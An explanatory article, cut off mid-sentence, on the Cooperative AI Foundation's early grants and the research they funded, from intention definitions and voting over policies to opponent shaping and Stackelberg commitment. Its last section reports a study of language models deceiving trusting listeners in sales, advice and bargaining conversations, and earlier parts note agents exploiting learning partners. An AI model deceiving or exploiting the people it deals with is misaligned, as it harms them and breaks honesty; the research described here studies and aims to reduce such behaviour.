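# The Cooperative AI Foundation's First Open Call for Research Grants

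## How the foundation opened its grants to applicants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity registered in England and Wales that funds research on how AI systems cooperate, bargain and avoid conflict. It started in 2021 with a promise of $15 million from a single donor. It chose the laboratories that received its first two grants, and other researchers had almost no way to apply. By December 2023 CAIF was running an open call, a public invitation to apply for grants.

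Allan Dafoe, who became chair of the foundation's board, announced it with colleagues in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, funded the foundation. In a statement on the foundation's first website, the center described its purpose as research on improving the lives of future generations. The center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. The foundation was not registered until 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

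CAIF exists to build the field of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. In *Cooperative AI Foundation*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist, CAIF explained that climate change, nuclear war and pandemics are problems of cooperation, and that AI could help solve them or make them worse.

Much of the work concerns mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the seller of a used car would accept as little as £4,000 and the buyer would pay up to £5,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Both therefore have a reason to bluff about their limits, and if both bluff too hard, they lose the sale and the £1,000 of gain they could have shared. People have customs, reputations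 and courts to help them in such situations. AI agents that bargain for people may lack all of these, though they may have unusual advantages, such as being able to show each other their code.

A working definition of cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also benefit others, across many settings and partners. In its charitable objects, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) uses the term for methods of achieving cooperation. On its mission page, it uses the term for the skills that promote cooperation, and adds that researchers still have to define the concept precisely. CAIF spent some of its early money on that work.

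### From chosen laboratories to a public call

CAIF's first grant, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, found the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. CAIF said on its *Announcements* page that its donor would give the lab another $3 million directly, so CAIF supplied a seventh of the announced money. The other 2021 grant paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. Schroeder de Witt worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. CAIF announced that grant as $200,000 and later listed it as £166,370.

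On the same page, CAIF said it hoped to support other individuals, groups and organisations soon but was "not yet in a position to accept grant applications". The only exception was small grants in urgent or exceptional cases, for which it provided a form. On its activities page, CAIF described the details of its calls for proposals as "forthcoming".

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) first invited applications for a series of online seminars, New Directions in Cooperative AI, which began in January 2022. According to its *Seminars* page, CAIF wanted outside speakers to propose a research agenda that many researchers could follow and that CAIF might fund, rather than present finished work as in an ordinary academic talk. Proposals could be up to two pages long. They had to cover what the field knew and still needed to know, why the agenda deserved priority, whether its insights would still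 matter as AI systems grew more powerful, and why it might *not* be a priority. CAIF promised an answer within a month and paid successful applicants $5,000 for preparing the talk.

The schedule lists five seminars. Conitzer gave the first on 20 January 2022, and Wolfram Barfuss, then at Tübingen and Princeton, gave the last on 19 May. Jesse Clifton with Sammy Martin, Edward Hughes of DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto gave the three in between. Conitzer already held a CAIF grant, Clifton had a CAIF affiliation and Hadfield was a trustee, so most of the talks came from people the foundation already knew. Barfuss later received a grant too, though that does not show that his talk led to it.

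CAIF's first grantmaking round was in progress on 31 December 2022, according to its accounts to that date (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022). Very little money had reached researchers by then. CAIF recorded £241,779 in grants in the year to June 2022, most of it presumably for the two laboratories, and £12,750 in the second half of 2022. It had an average of three employees over those six months and £201,436 in the bank, with about £2.26 million still to come in. An organisation of that size would have struggled to run a large public competition.

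CAIF reported in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) that it approved grants worth £1,811,577 in 2023, well over its target of $1.18 million. It also rebuilt its grant process and, at the end of the year, published its "first grant call under the new system". The process allowed for four calls a year. Staff would review the applications first, then outside experts, then a Grantmaking Committee that included external advisers. CAIF timed these steps to fit its board meetings, so that promising applicants could quickly receive approval or a request for revisions.

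DevelopmentAid, a site that lists funding opportunities, posted the call on 8 December 2023 under the title *Call for Proposals* (2023). No text of an earlier call from 2022 or 2023 has surfaced, nor has any earlier deadline, budget or number of applicants. The index of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* lists no posts about grants between October 2022 and May 2024. This is weak evidence that there was no earlier call, because the index also omits the December 2023 call.

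CAIF's phrase about the new system does not make clear whether the old one used calls or relied on invitations and personal contact. In its 2023 report, CAIF mentioned senior researchers who had volunteered to help review grant applications that year, so it was receiving applications in some form, but these may have followed private conversations rather than a public notice. The December 2023 call is the earliest that can be shown to have been open to anyone.

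### What CAIF asked of a proposal

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose its main criteria well before its first open call. An early CAIF page already had a section headed "Tractability, Importance, and Neglectedness", three criteria that other philanthropic funders also use, and the seminar form used the same words.

CAIF defines importance as importance for the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all. A theorem that settles a long debate in game theory may count for little if it does not help anyone build more cooperative systems. CAIF's definition of "advanced" also includes systems that may exist in ten or twenty years, together with the people and organisations around them. A finding that depends on a quirk of a current model would therefore fare badly.

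CAIF considers a project neglected if it would probably not happen without CAIF's money. Its example of a project that fails this test is one where several groups are knowingly racing to solve the same problem. CAIF would rather spend elsewhere, even though academics may see such competition as a sign of a good problem. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. It is also a little awkward for CAIF, which has mostly funded established professors at rich universities, some of whom might have found other funding.

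Tractability, the simplest of the tests, is whether an area lends itself to progress. CAIF's approach here is close to ordinary academic practice. Tractability tends to conflict with neglectedness, because easier problems tend to attract more people. CAIF also leaves some room for curiosity and luck, because it considers scientific progress hard to predict.

CAIF also looks for differential progress, which means advancing abilities that make cooperation more likely faster than abilities that also serve deception or coercion. The concern is that the two kinds of ability overlap. An agent that can work out what the car's buyer really wants can reach a good deal sooner, or it can charge the most the buyer will pay. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can use the same means to bind itself to a threat. CAIF wants the cooperative gain to be large relative to the dangerous one. It does not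 require research to be free of dangerous uses, which would rule out much of the field. The ratio is difficult to judge before the research is done, and CAIF has since funded work on measuring it. One of its later awards went to a project at Uppsala University on the coercive capabilities of AI systems (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

The practical terms of the December 2023 call are known only from secondhand sources. DevelopmentAid listed a minimum grant of £10,000, with no maximum and no total budget, for applicants anywhere in the world. It last updated the entry a year later, so some details could be newer than the posting date. The minimum was certainly in force by the following summer. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2024), an article on the technology site ICTworks, included it in the terms for a 28 July 2024 deadline, along with a 10% cap on overheads, the share of a grant that a university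 may keep for its general costs. The "GBP 150,000" in its headline was only the approximate median of CAIF's past grants, which ranged from £10,000 to £385,000.

The two-year limit comes from TheShareWay's *Cooperative AI Research Grants*, an undated summary on another listings site. The summary also gives no maximum sum and includes disciplines beyond computer science. That broad scope matches *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), in which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) recalled making the scope of its 2024 program as inclusive as it could. The two-year limit therefore very probably applied from the start, though no dated copy confirms it.

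Each project had to address a problem of cooperation or multi-agent interaction that involved AI systems. Its results had to be relevant to the most advanced systems, including future ones, and promise a major contribution to AI that benefits society. Vota reproduced some sample questions, including how to evaluate the properties of language models that affect cooperation, and whether it matters that AI systems can be transparent or easy to copy. Applicants submitted full proposals straight away. The foundation added short pre-proposals, a fixed list of research areas and a separate track for early-career researchers for 2025.

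Two invented proposals, neither of them a real application, may make the tests more concrete.

Two researchers might, for example, request £150,000 over two years to study AI agents that bargain for different towns over water from a shared reservoir. They would give the agents a device for making binding promises and measure how often the towns reach a deal that leaves all of them better off. They would then repeat the trials with agents that use the device to make threats, such as draining the reservoir unless they get two-thirds of the water. This proposal would probably pass, because the problem will outlast any one model, no company has an obvious reason to pay for the work, and existing language models are good enough for the trials. The experiment also addresses differential progress, since its aim is a device that holds agents to their deals but is useless for blackmail.

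A hypothetical team might want the same sum for a purchasing agent that helps retailers haggle by estimating, from a supplier's emails, the lowest price the supplier would accept. The topic is a mixed-motive setting with AI in it, and the project is tractable, perhaps more so than the reservoir study, but it should still fail. Retailers would gladly pay for such a tool, so CAIF's money would change little. Much of the retailer's gain would also be the supplier's loss, and a manipulative agent needs the same skill at finding the other side's limit. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), CAIF later told applicants that it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually attract other money.

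### The early grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) awarded seven research grants (the early grants) after its two grants of 2021 and before any from its four application deadlines of 2024 (the 2024 rounds). It ran the 2024 rounds under what it called a new grant program. The details below come from the foundation's list of awards (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

| Investigators | Institution | Years | Sum |
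|---|---|---|---|
| Akbir Khan | University College London | 2023 | GBP 10,000 |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | 2023–2025 | USD 123,682 |
| Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | 2023–2025 | EUR 172,000 |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | Harvard | 2024 | USD 140,000 |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | 2024–2025 | USD 233,264 |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | 2024–2025 | USD 500,000 |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | 2023–2025 | USD 450,000 |

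The awards in the table total USD 1,446,946, EUR 172,000 and GBP 10,000. The table leaves out $134,175 that went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the same period, because it paid for a contest. CAIF awarded these sums project by project, and they are not the budget of any call. In its 2023 report, CAIF planned to commit up to £1.57 million in 2024, which is the closest figure to a budget for the open call, but that amount also had to cover possible fellowships, contests and minor grants.

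CAIF had committed the money for all the projects in the table before the new program reached its first deadline, in January 2024, although three of them began only that year. CAIF records a grant in its accounts in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer still has conditions to meet, and the 2023 accounts have an entry for every institution in the table, with Khan's grant under Khan's own name. The amounts also match. Stanford's £392,695 equals $500,000 at about $1.273 to the pound. At that rate, Harvard's £293,158 equals its two grants combined, and the payments to Washington and the University of California total $450,000.

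The exception is Cornell, for which the accounts record £194,277. At the same exchange rate, that is twice the $123,682 on CAIF's list, almost to the dollar. The list may include only one of two equal instalments, or a bookkeeper may have counted the grant twice. The rest of the £1,811,577 for 2023 is the MIT money and £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon, presumably a further part of Conitzer's 2021 grant.

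CAIF's figures for 2024 support the same conclusion, though this requires some inference. CAIF said the 2024 rounds produced three awards worth about £660,000, but did not name them in that announcement. Its chronological list of grants shows one to the University of Michigan and one to the University of Washington after the seven early grants, and the following year's list includes a grant to Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard. The entries for those three universities in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) add up to £678,818, close enough for exchange rates to explain the gap. It is very likely that these are the three awards and that none of the seven early grants was among them.

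The most likely source for most of the seven is the grantmaking round that was in progress in December 2022, but neither the accounts nor the list of grants links them to that round or to any public invitation.

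## Funded work on intention, group choice and collective learning

Four of the seven early grants funded fairly theoretical research. The projects at Harvard and Bonn each led to a paper that acknowledges CAIF. The main evidence for the Cornell and Stanford projects is CAIF's own description of what the researchers planned.

### Defining intention

Agents that want to cooperate often have to work out what their partners are trying to do. A driver who slows down before a junction may be making room for another car or looking for a house number. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, set out to define intent in a useful way. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, the definition would include the collective intent that agents need to pursue a joint objective. Halpern would also explore ways for agents to signal their intentions and to reward or punish one another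 based on how reliable those signals were.

Halpern had already defined intention for a single agent in 2018 with Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also later received a CAIF grant. The abstract appears in *Joseph Halpern Publishes “Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility”* (2018), a notice from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. They define intention relative to an "epistemic state", which combines a probability over causal models with a utility function on outcomes, so intention depends on what the agent thinks its actions would cause and how much it wants each result.

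The definition works by a counterfactual test. The agent has chosen an action *a* over some alternatives, which form the "reference set" in the version that *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) reproduces. Suppose the agent could be certain that some variable *O* would turn out just as it would under *a*, whatever the agent did. If at least one alternative would then be as good as *a*, the agent chose *a* in order to affect *O*. With EU for expected utility, the condition is:

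EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* held as *a* would have made it), for some alternative *a′*

Sometimes variables pass the test only as a group, and the definition then uses a set with no unnecessary variables. The agent intends a particular value of *O* if it also believes that value is possible and prefers no other possible value.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by other researchers, gives the example of a robot surgeon whose operation kills a patient it meant to save. Invented numbers can illustrate how Halpern's test handles such a case. The patient's survival is worth 100 to the robot, operating costs it 1 in effort, the operation works nine times in ten, and the patient will certainly die without it. Operating is therefore worth 89 and doing nothing is worth 0. The test then holds the patient's fate at whatever the operation would have brought about, even if the robot does nothing.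 Doing nothing is now worth 90, more than operating, so the robot was operating for the sake of the patient's fate, and it intended survival because it prefers survival to death. If the patient's scar is held fixed instead, the robot would still operate, because a scar without a cure is worth nothing to it, so the scar is a side effect.

A group's shared intentions are harder to define because they depend on what the members believe about one another. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) had studied those beliefs in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*. They thank the US Army Research Office and other funders but not CAIF, so the paper is background to the grant, not a result of it.

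Contrary to a long-held view among theorists, Friedenberg and Halpern argue that joint action does not require common belief, because partners may act at different times. Common belief means that everyone believes that everyone will do their part, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. In one of their examples, rescuers shore up a collapsed building so that a robot can later remove the roof. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes close to eight. By then the robot has to allow for the possibility that the rescuers have given up on it and are waiting for heavy machinery, which is a week away. The two sides never have common belief in the plan, so a robot that required it would not start. Still, each side can believe in the plan when it does its own part.

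Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define *action-stamped* common belief, which counts only what agents believe at the times when they act. Here, E(φ) means that every member believes φ whenever that member is acting on the group's plan. The group has action-stamped common belief in φ if E(φ), E(E(φ)), E(E(E(φ))) and so on are all true. If φ is the statement that everyone acts when they are supposed to, the group always has action-stamped common belief in φ exactly when no member ever acts without believing φ. The proof is short, and Friedenberg and Halpern accept that the idea may seem obvious in retrospect. The result concerns only beliefs about what others will do, so a definition of shared intention would need a further part. CAIF's description of the Cornell project covers only plans, and it is unclear whether Halpern's team completed that part or the signalling mechanisms.

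The paper's bibliography, which is relevant to the date of CAIF's first call, lists a page on CAIF's website titled *Evaluation for Cooperative AI: Call for Proposals*. The page is dated 2022, and Friedenberg and Halpern consulted it on 25 October of that year. CAIF was therefore inviting proposals on at least one theme more than a year before the call of December 2023, which is consistent with the grantmaking round in progress at the end of 2022. The terms of the 2022 call remain unknown, and nothing connects the Cornell grant to it.

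### Judging help and hindrance

The Stanford project Action Explanation through Counterfactual Simulation, by psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh, was to study intention from the observer's side by modeling how people decide that one agent has helped or hindered another. Sadigh was already known to the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose current list of seminars from the first half of 2022 includes her talk on learning from human data, which was not on the original schedule.

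Counterfactual simulation means rerunning an event in the imagination with something changed. Earlier models based on it explained judgements about physical causes, such as whether one ball knocked another through a gate. The observer imagines what the second ball would have done without the first, and repeats this several times with small variations because the ball's path is uncertain. The more often the second ball misses the gate in these simulations, the more strongly the observer judges that the first ball was the cause.

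When the model is applied to agents instead of balls, it also has to infer what they wanted. Suppose one agent moves a box and another then gets through a doorway. If the second agent fails to get through in 80 of 100 imagined reruns without the first, the first made a large difference. Whether it *helped* may still depend on why it moved the box, since it may have wanted the box for itself. In another case, an agent might go out of its way to clear a path that was already clear, which would be a kind act with no effect. According to CAIF's summary, Gerstenberg and Sadigh hypothesize that people are sensitive both to an agent's causal role and to what its actions reveal about its intentions.

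To test this, they planned to put increasingly capable agents into simulated environments and ask human participants to evaluate what happened. A good model would predict those evaluations better than one that looked only at causes or only at intentions. CAIF's summary doesn't include the number of participants or a measure of fit, so readers can't tell from it whether the hypothesis held up. The grant ran into 2025. CAIF's associate director, Cecilia Elena Tilli, wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that many CAIF-funded projects were still unfinished that March and that it was early to judge their long-term impact.

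### Combining several people's preferences

Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard looked for ways to combine the wishes of a group's members into one policy, a complete rule for how an AI system serving the group acts in every situation. When those wishes conflict, even perfect information about them may not determine what the system should do.

The obvious method is to add up utilities, the numbers that express how much each person values a result. If policy A gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and policy B gives them 5 and 4, then A has the higher sum, 10 to 9. But B has the higher Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, by 20 to 9, because a product falls sharply when anyone is left with very little. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the geometric mean, here the square root of the product, which ranks the policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

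The product is also less sensitive to arbitrary units. Tripling the second person's utilities gives 9 and 3 for A, and 5 and 12 for B. The sum is now higher for B, by 17 to 12, although neither person's preferences have changed. The product is still higher for B, by 60 to 27, because tripling one person's utilities triples every product. Nash welfare does depend on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to the second person's original utilities makes the products 99 for A and 70 for B, which reverses the choice. People who use Nash welfare therefore have to agree on a zero point first, such as the policy that each person likes least.

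CAIF expected the project to study both Nash welfare and voting. The resulting paper, *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), is mainly about voting and acknowledges partial support from CAIF. Voting suits the problem because a ranking has no units or zero point, but there can be too many policies for anyone to rank. A system that can meet 243 situations and take six actions in each has 6²⁴³ possible policies, even without counting those that act at random.

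Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time the system would spend taking each action in each situation. These shares serve as coordinates, so each policy is a point in a many-sided solid. The researchers measure volume instead of counting policies, so a person's score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume that contains policies the person likes no better. A score of 0.8 means the person likes the policy at least as much as about 80% of the possibilities.

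Ordinary voting rules can then use these scores. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score. The "max-quantile" rule picks the policy whose lowest score from any person is as high as possible. To find it, the algorithm sets a target score, works out the return each person would need to reach it, and checks whether any policy meets all these minimums at once. It then raises or lowers the target and tries again.

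The main theorem guarantees that some policy scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, with everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof starts from the solid's centre of mass. In 1960 the mathematician Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through this point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each person's preferences define such a cut, with worse policies on one side and better ones on the other, so everyone prefers the policy at the centre to at least 37% of the possible policies. The guarantee is modest, since someone might prefer almost all of the other 63%, but no higher figure would hold in every case. If each of many people wants the system to spend all its time on a different action, no policy can score much above 37% with all of them.

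Some familiar voting rules are much harder to compute. Finding the policy that is the outright favourite of the most people is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can solve every case or even guarantee a decent approximation. Approval voting is also NP-hard if people approve only policies in roughly their top eighth. In practice, standard optimisation software computed each rule in less than ten minutes with 243 situations, six actions and ten people, after up to two hours spent sampling policies to estimate the volumes.

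The experiment simulated an inspector responsible for five warehouses who can check only one at a time. Unchecked warehouses tend to go from normal to risky and then have an incident. In one version, five stakeholders each cared about a single warehouse, and in the other, ten stakeholders each cared about a random selection. Alamdari and colleagues also randomly scaled the stakeholders' penalties for incidents, so some counted far more than others in a plain sum. The table shows averages over ten runs, with all stakeholders' results rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A Gini index of 0 means perfect equality.

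| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The voting rules did far better on both measures, and max-quantile gave the most equal results. The comparison is a little unfair to the sum, though, because a sum doesn't work with random scales. The experiment did not test a sum taken after converting everyone to the same scale, which a practical designer might try first.

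The project delivered about half of the work planned in CAIF's summary. It produced voting methods and a careful study of how hard they are to compute. The plan also included learning people's preferences by watching their behaviour, but Alamdari and colleagues assume that someone has already done this accurately. They use Nash welfare only to score the other rules. No human participants gave the "subjective assessments" of the resulting behaviour that CAIF had described. The grant ran through 2025, so the rest may have come later.

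### When learning agents come to cooperate

Procaccia's methods require a designer who chooses on behalf of the group. Wolfram Barfuss's project at Bonn used the public goods game to study when agents learn to cooperate without being designed to.

In a typical version, four players each hold 10 units and decide whether to put them into a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all four contribute, each ends up with 16. If one player keeps the 10 units, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and everyone receives 12, so the free rider has 22 and the others have 12. A player gets back only 0.4 of each unit contributed, so a player does better by keeping the units, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, all four are left with 10.

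The calculation changes if free riding can damage later rounds. The free rider gains 6 today. If free riding also added a 10% chance of that player losing more than 60 in a later disaster, contributing would be the better choice even for someone with no concern for the others, as long as they cared enough about the future.

*Collective cooperative intelligence*, by Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, builds its example on this mechanism. *PNAS* published the paper in June 2025 as a perspective, a format for arguing a position, and it acknowledges CAIF's support. It argues that complexity scientists, who understand how cooperation arises among very simple agents, should work with researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who build sophisticated agents whose collective behaviour is hard to explain. Barfuss had made the same case under the same title in a CAIF seminar three years earlier.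 His slides (Barfuss, 2022) present the bridge between the two fields as important, neglected and tractable, which are CAIF's own three criteria. CAIF's seminar list identifies Lewis Hammond, one of the paper's fourteen authors, as a member of the foundation.

The method replaces noisy simulations of learning with equations that describe the average course of learning. At each step, an agent updates the probability of each action like this:

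new probability = old probability × exp(learning rate × error) ÷ *Z*

The error is how much better or worse the action turned out than the agent expected, averaged over chance, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent contributes half the time, its learning rate is 1, and the errors are +0.5 for contributing and −0.5 for keeping. After one step, it contributes 73% of the time. Such equations are quick to solve, so researchers can start the agents from hundreds of points and map where each one leads.

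In the paper's example, two agents play a public goods game in an environment that can collapse. Each agent that refuses to contribute adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at that step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step until the environment recovers. Recovery has a 1% chance at each step, so it takes 100 steps on average.

The outcome depends on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agents give future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. From every starting point, both agents learned to defect when it was below about 0.7 and to cooperate when it was above about 0.85. In between, the result depended on how cooperative they were at the start. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until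 it reached about 0.7. A group that has learned to cooperate can therefore continue under conditions that would not have led it to switch from defection.

The timing of learning may matter most to people who test AI agents. Near the tipping point, learning took about ten times as long as it did with high discount factors. Two runs with almost identical starts seemed to settle after about 180 steps, stayed there for over 200 more, and then moved to very different strategies. A tester who stopped when behaviour looked stable could have drawn the wrong conclusion about both runs.

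The example mostly illustrates a known effect, since Barfuss and other colleagues had already shown in 2020 that concern for the future can produce cooperation under threat of collapse. Averaging out luck may also remove something important, because Barfuss and a co-author found in 2023 that the randomness of real learning itself promotes cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that large, realistic learning systems show the same tipping points, but leave systematic study of this to future work.

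In its summary, CAIF had promised large-scale public goods games and an account of how groups and individuals affect each other's willingness to cooperate. The *PNAS* paper has only two agents and lists cooperation in large groups among the open problems. Barfuss submitted it in December 2023, during the first year of the grant, so it is better evidence of the project's early work than of its final results.

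## Funded work on learning agents and language models

The two agents in Barfuss's model learn at the same time, and neither tries to influence what the other learns. Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, used the smallest of the early grants to study agents that try to influence what other agents learn.

### Steering how others learn

An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses its actions partly for their effect on how the other players learn. A parent does something similar by ignoring tantrums and answering polite requests. Researchers often study the idea in the prisoner's dilemma, in effect a two-player public goods game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Two ordinary learning agents tend to end up defecting, but an agent that takes its partner's learning into account may be able to teach its partner that cooperating leads to better outcomes.

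Earlier shaping methods worked mainly in games where cooperating is a single move. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, extended the approach to games where it takes a series of moves. Their method, Shaper, learns in two nested loops:

1. A trial starts with a new partner that has not yet learned the game.
2. The two agents play one episode, and the partner then adjusts its strategy to earn more.
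3. Shaper keeps its memory of that episode while it plays the next one, so it can respond to the way the partner is changing.
4. After a set number of episodes, the trial ends. The training algorithm adds up Shaper's rewards from the whole trial, adjusts Shaper to increase that total, and clears its memory.

Because only the total counts, Shaper can give up reward early in a trial if this teaches the partner habits that pay off later.

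In one of the larger games, two agents walk around a grid and collect coins marked "cooperate" or "defect". When one catches the other in a beam, both receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's chance of cooperating is the fraction of its coins marked "cooperate". An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates 25% of the time. The table shows average rewards per episode with an ordinary learner as the partner. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd are earlier shaping methods.

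| Agent | Own reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Both sides did far better with every shaping method than when two ordinary learners played each other. The partner did slightly better with the older methods, but Shaper produced the highest total. It did this by picking up almost all the coins in the first 20 episodes, especially the defect coins. That left the partner mostly cooperate coins, which earned it some reward, and it kept collecting them. This strategy depends on the game, since a negotiator can rarely take away the other side's means of defecting.

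In simpler games, Shaper exploited its partner. In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each lost 2 points per step. When Shaper played an ordinary learner, Shaper lost 0.1 and its partner lost 2.8, more than it would have lost with another ordinary learner. Khan and colleagues accept that people could use shaping for good or ill. CAIF's test of differential progress is meant for research with both kinds of use, and the results are mixed by that test.

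Shaper also exploited its partner in the Coin Game, a common test for such methods, but Khan and colleagues concluded that it is a poor one. The Good Shepherd, with almost no memory, did about as well there as Shaper because the positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just defected. A skilled agent could also stop a beginner from learning anything by reaching every coin first.

In most of these results, one side shapes and the other simply learns. When Khan and colleagues paired trained shapers with each other in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, two Shapers earned about 16.5 each, but a Shaper and an M-FOS agent playing each other earned only 7.3 and 5.1 respectively.

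The paper acknowledges a CAIF grant and other funders. It largely matches the plan, which was to test existing methods with new learners and environments and extend them to more complex games. It matches the plan least on new learners, because the training partners were all ordinary learners that used the same basic algorithm.

### Committing first

A shaper influences partners while they are still learning. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard instead looked for strategies that hold up after the others have adapted as far as they can. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, a follower chooses its best reply, and the leader has picked the commitment that earns it the most given that reply. In this small example, the leader chooses the row and the follower the column, and the leader's payoff comes first:

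| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower chooses. The follower expects Up and chooses Left, so the leader gets 2 and the follower 1. If the leader first commits to Down, the follower chooses Right, and they get 3 and 2. Both gain, although the leader has given up the move that looked better. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would do better by switching to Up and getting 4.

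Commitment can also hurt the follower. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up at random just under two-thirds of the time. Right is still the follower's best reply, but the follower gets only about 0.67, less than the 1 it would get if both moved at the same time. The leader gets about 3.67.

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) ask how agents can learn such commitments in games with many steps. Relearning the follower's best reply every time the leader's strategy changes is slow, so they train the follower once, in advance, against many random leaders. Each game then opens with a few questions to the leader, and the follower sees the answers. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, three questions are enough: what the leader does on the first step, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects.

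They prove that if the leader experiences these questions as part of its own training, it faces a standard single-agent learning problem. They also prove that common learning methods can fail if the follower gives its best reply from the first step. For example, a leader might secure cooperation by threatening to punish defection. If the follower then never defects, the leader never carries out the threat, so it can't learn from its training that the threat matters.

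In 12 repeated games with two moves each, the method reached or came very close to the best possible result after about 50,000 steps. The published results for the Good Shepherd came after 1.28 billion steps, but its developers published no learning curves, so it may have converged much earlier. A fairer comparison is with another method, which needed at least 500,000 steps and was still far from the best result after 2 million in most of the harder games.

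Gerstgrasser and Parkes also tried a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which one player receives all the bullets and can fire or sell them. The seller earns 0.1 for each alien it shoots and the buyer earns 1.0, so both can gain from a sale. When the seller was the leader, it learned to charge nearly what a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer was the leader, it learned to accept only a low price. Either way, the bullets were sold and the leader took most of the gain. The same kind of commitment would get the used car sold, for close to £5,000 if the seller committed first and close to £4,000 if the buyer did.

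CAIF expected a new method for learning Stackelberg equilibria and applications that foster cooperation in economic settings. The paper contains the method, the theory and a small market. Its experiments do not test whether a leader can get several others to cooperate, because each leader pursued its own reward against a single follower. CAIF lists the grant under 2024, although the paper's June 2023 version already acknowledges CAIF. The paper first appeared in October 2022, so much of the work probably came before the funding.

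### Negotiation and deception in language models

Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley planned a benchmark (a standard set of tests) to test how language models cooperate with people in conversation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, it would measure negotiation, deception, modelling of other agents and moral reasoning. A series of separate papers followed, not all of which clearly belong to the grant.

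*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) provides eight tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning over several turns of text. Levine was a co-author, but Jaques was not. The paper acknowledges CAIF, but only one task, Car Dealer, involves negotiation. One model plays the seller and another simulates the buyer. Each side has three possible styles, and a seller who likes giving discounts should do best with a buyer who likes getting them.

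The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small model even then, and gave GPT-4 worked examples of the tasks. On a scale where 50 is the average result in the training data and 100 is the maximum, the best GPT-2 version scored 57.2 on Car Dealer and GPT-4 scored 53.5. These scores are now outdated. They are also little evidence about cooperation, because the seller aimed to sell at a high price and the benchmark was meant to compare training methods.

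The second paper, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), also acknowledges CAIF and has Jaques and Levine as senior authors. It studied four kinds of conversation: a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over a set of items. One model played the possible deceiver, another a trusting listener, and a third judged the conversation.

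Their new measure, belief misalignment, depends on what the listener ends up believing:

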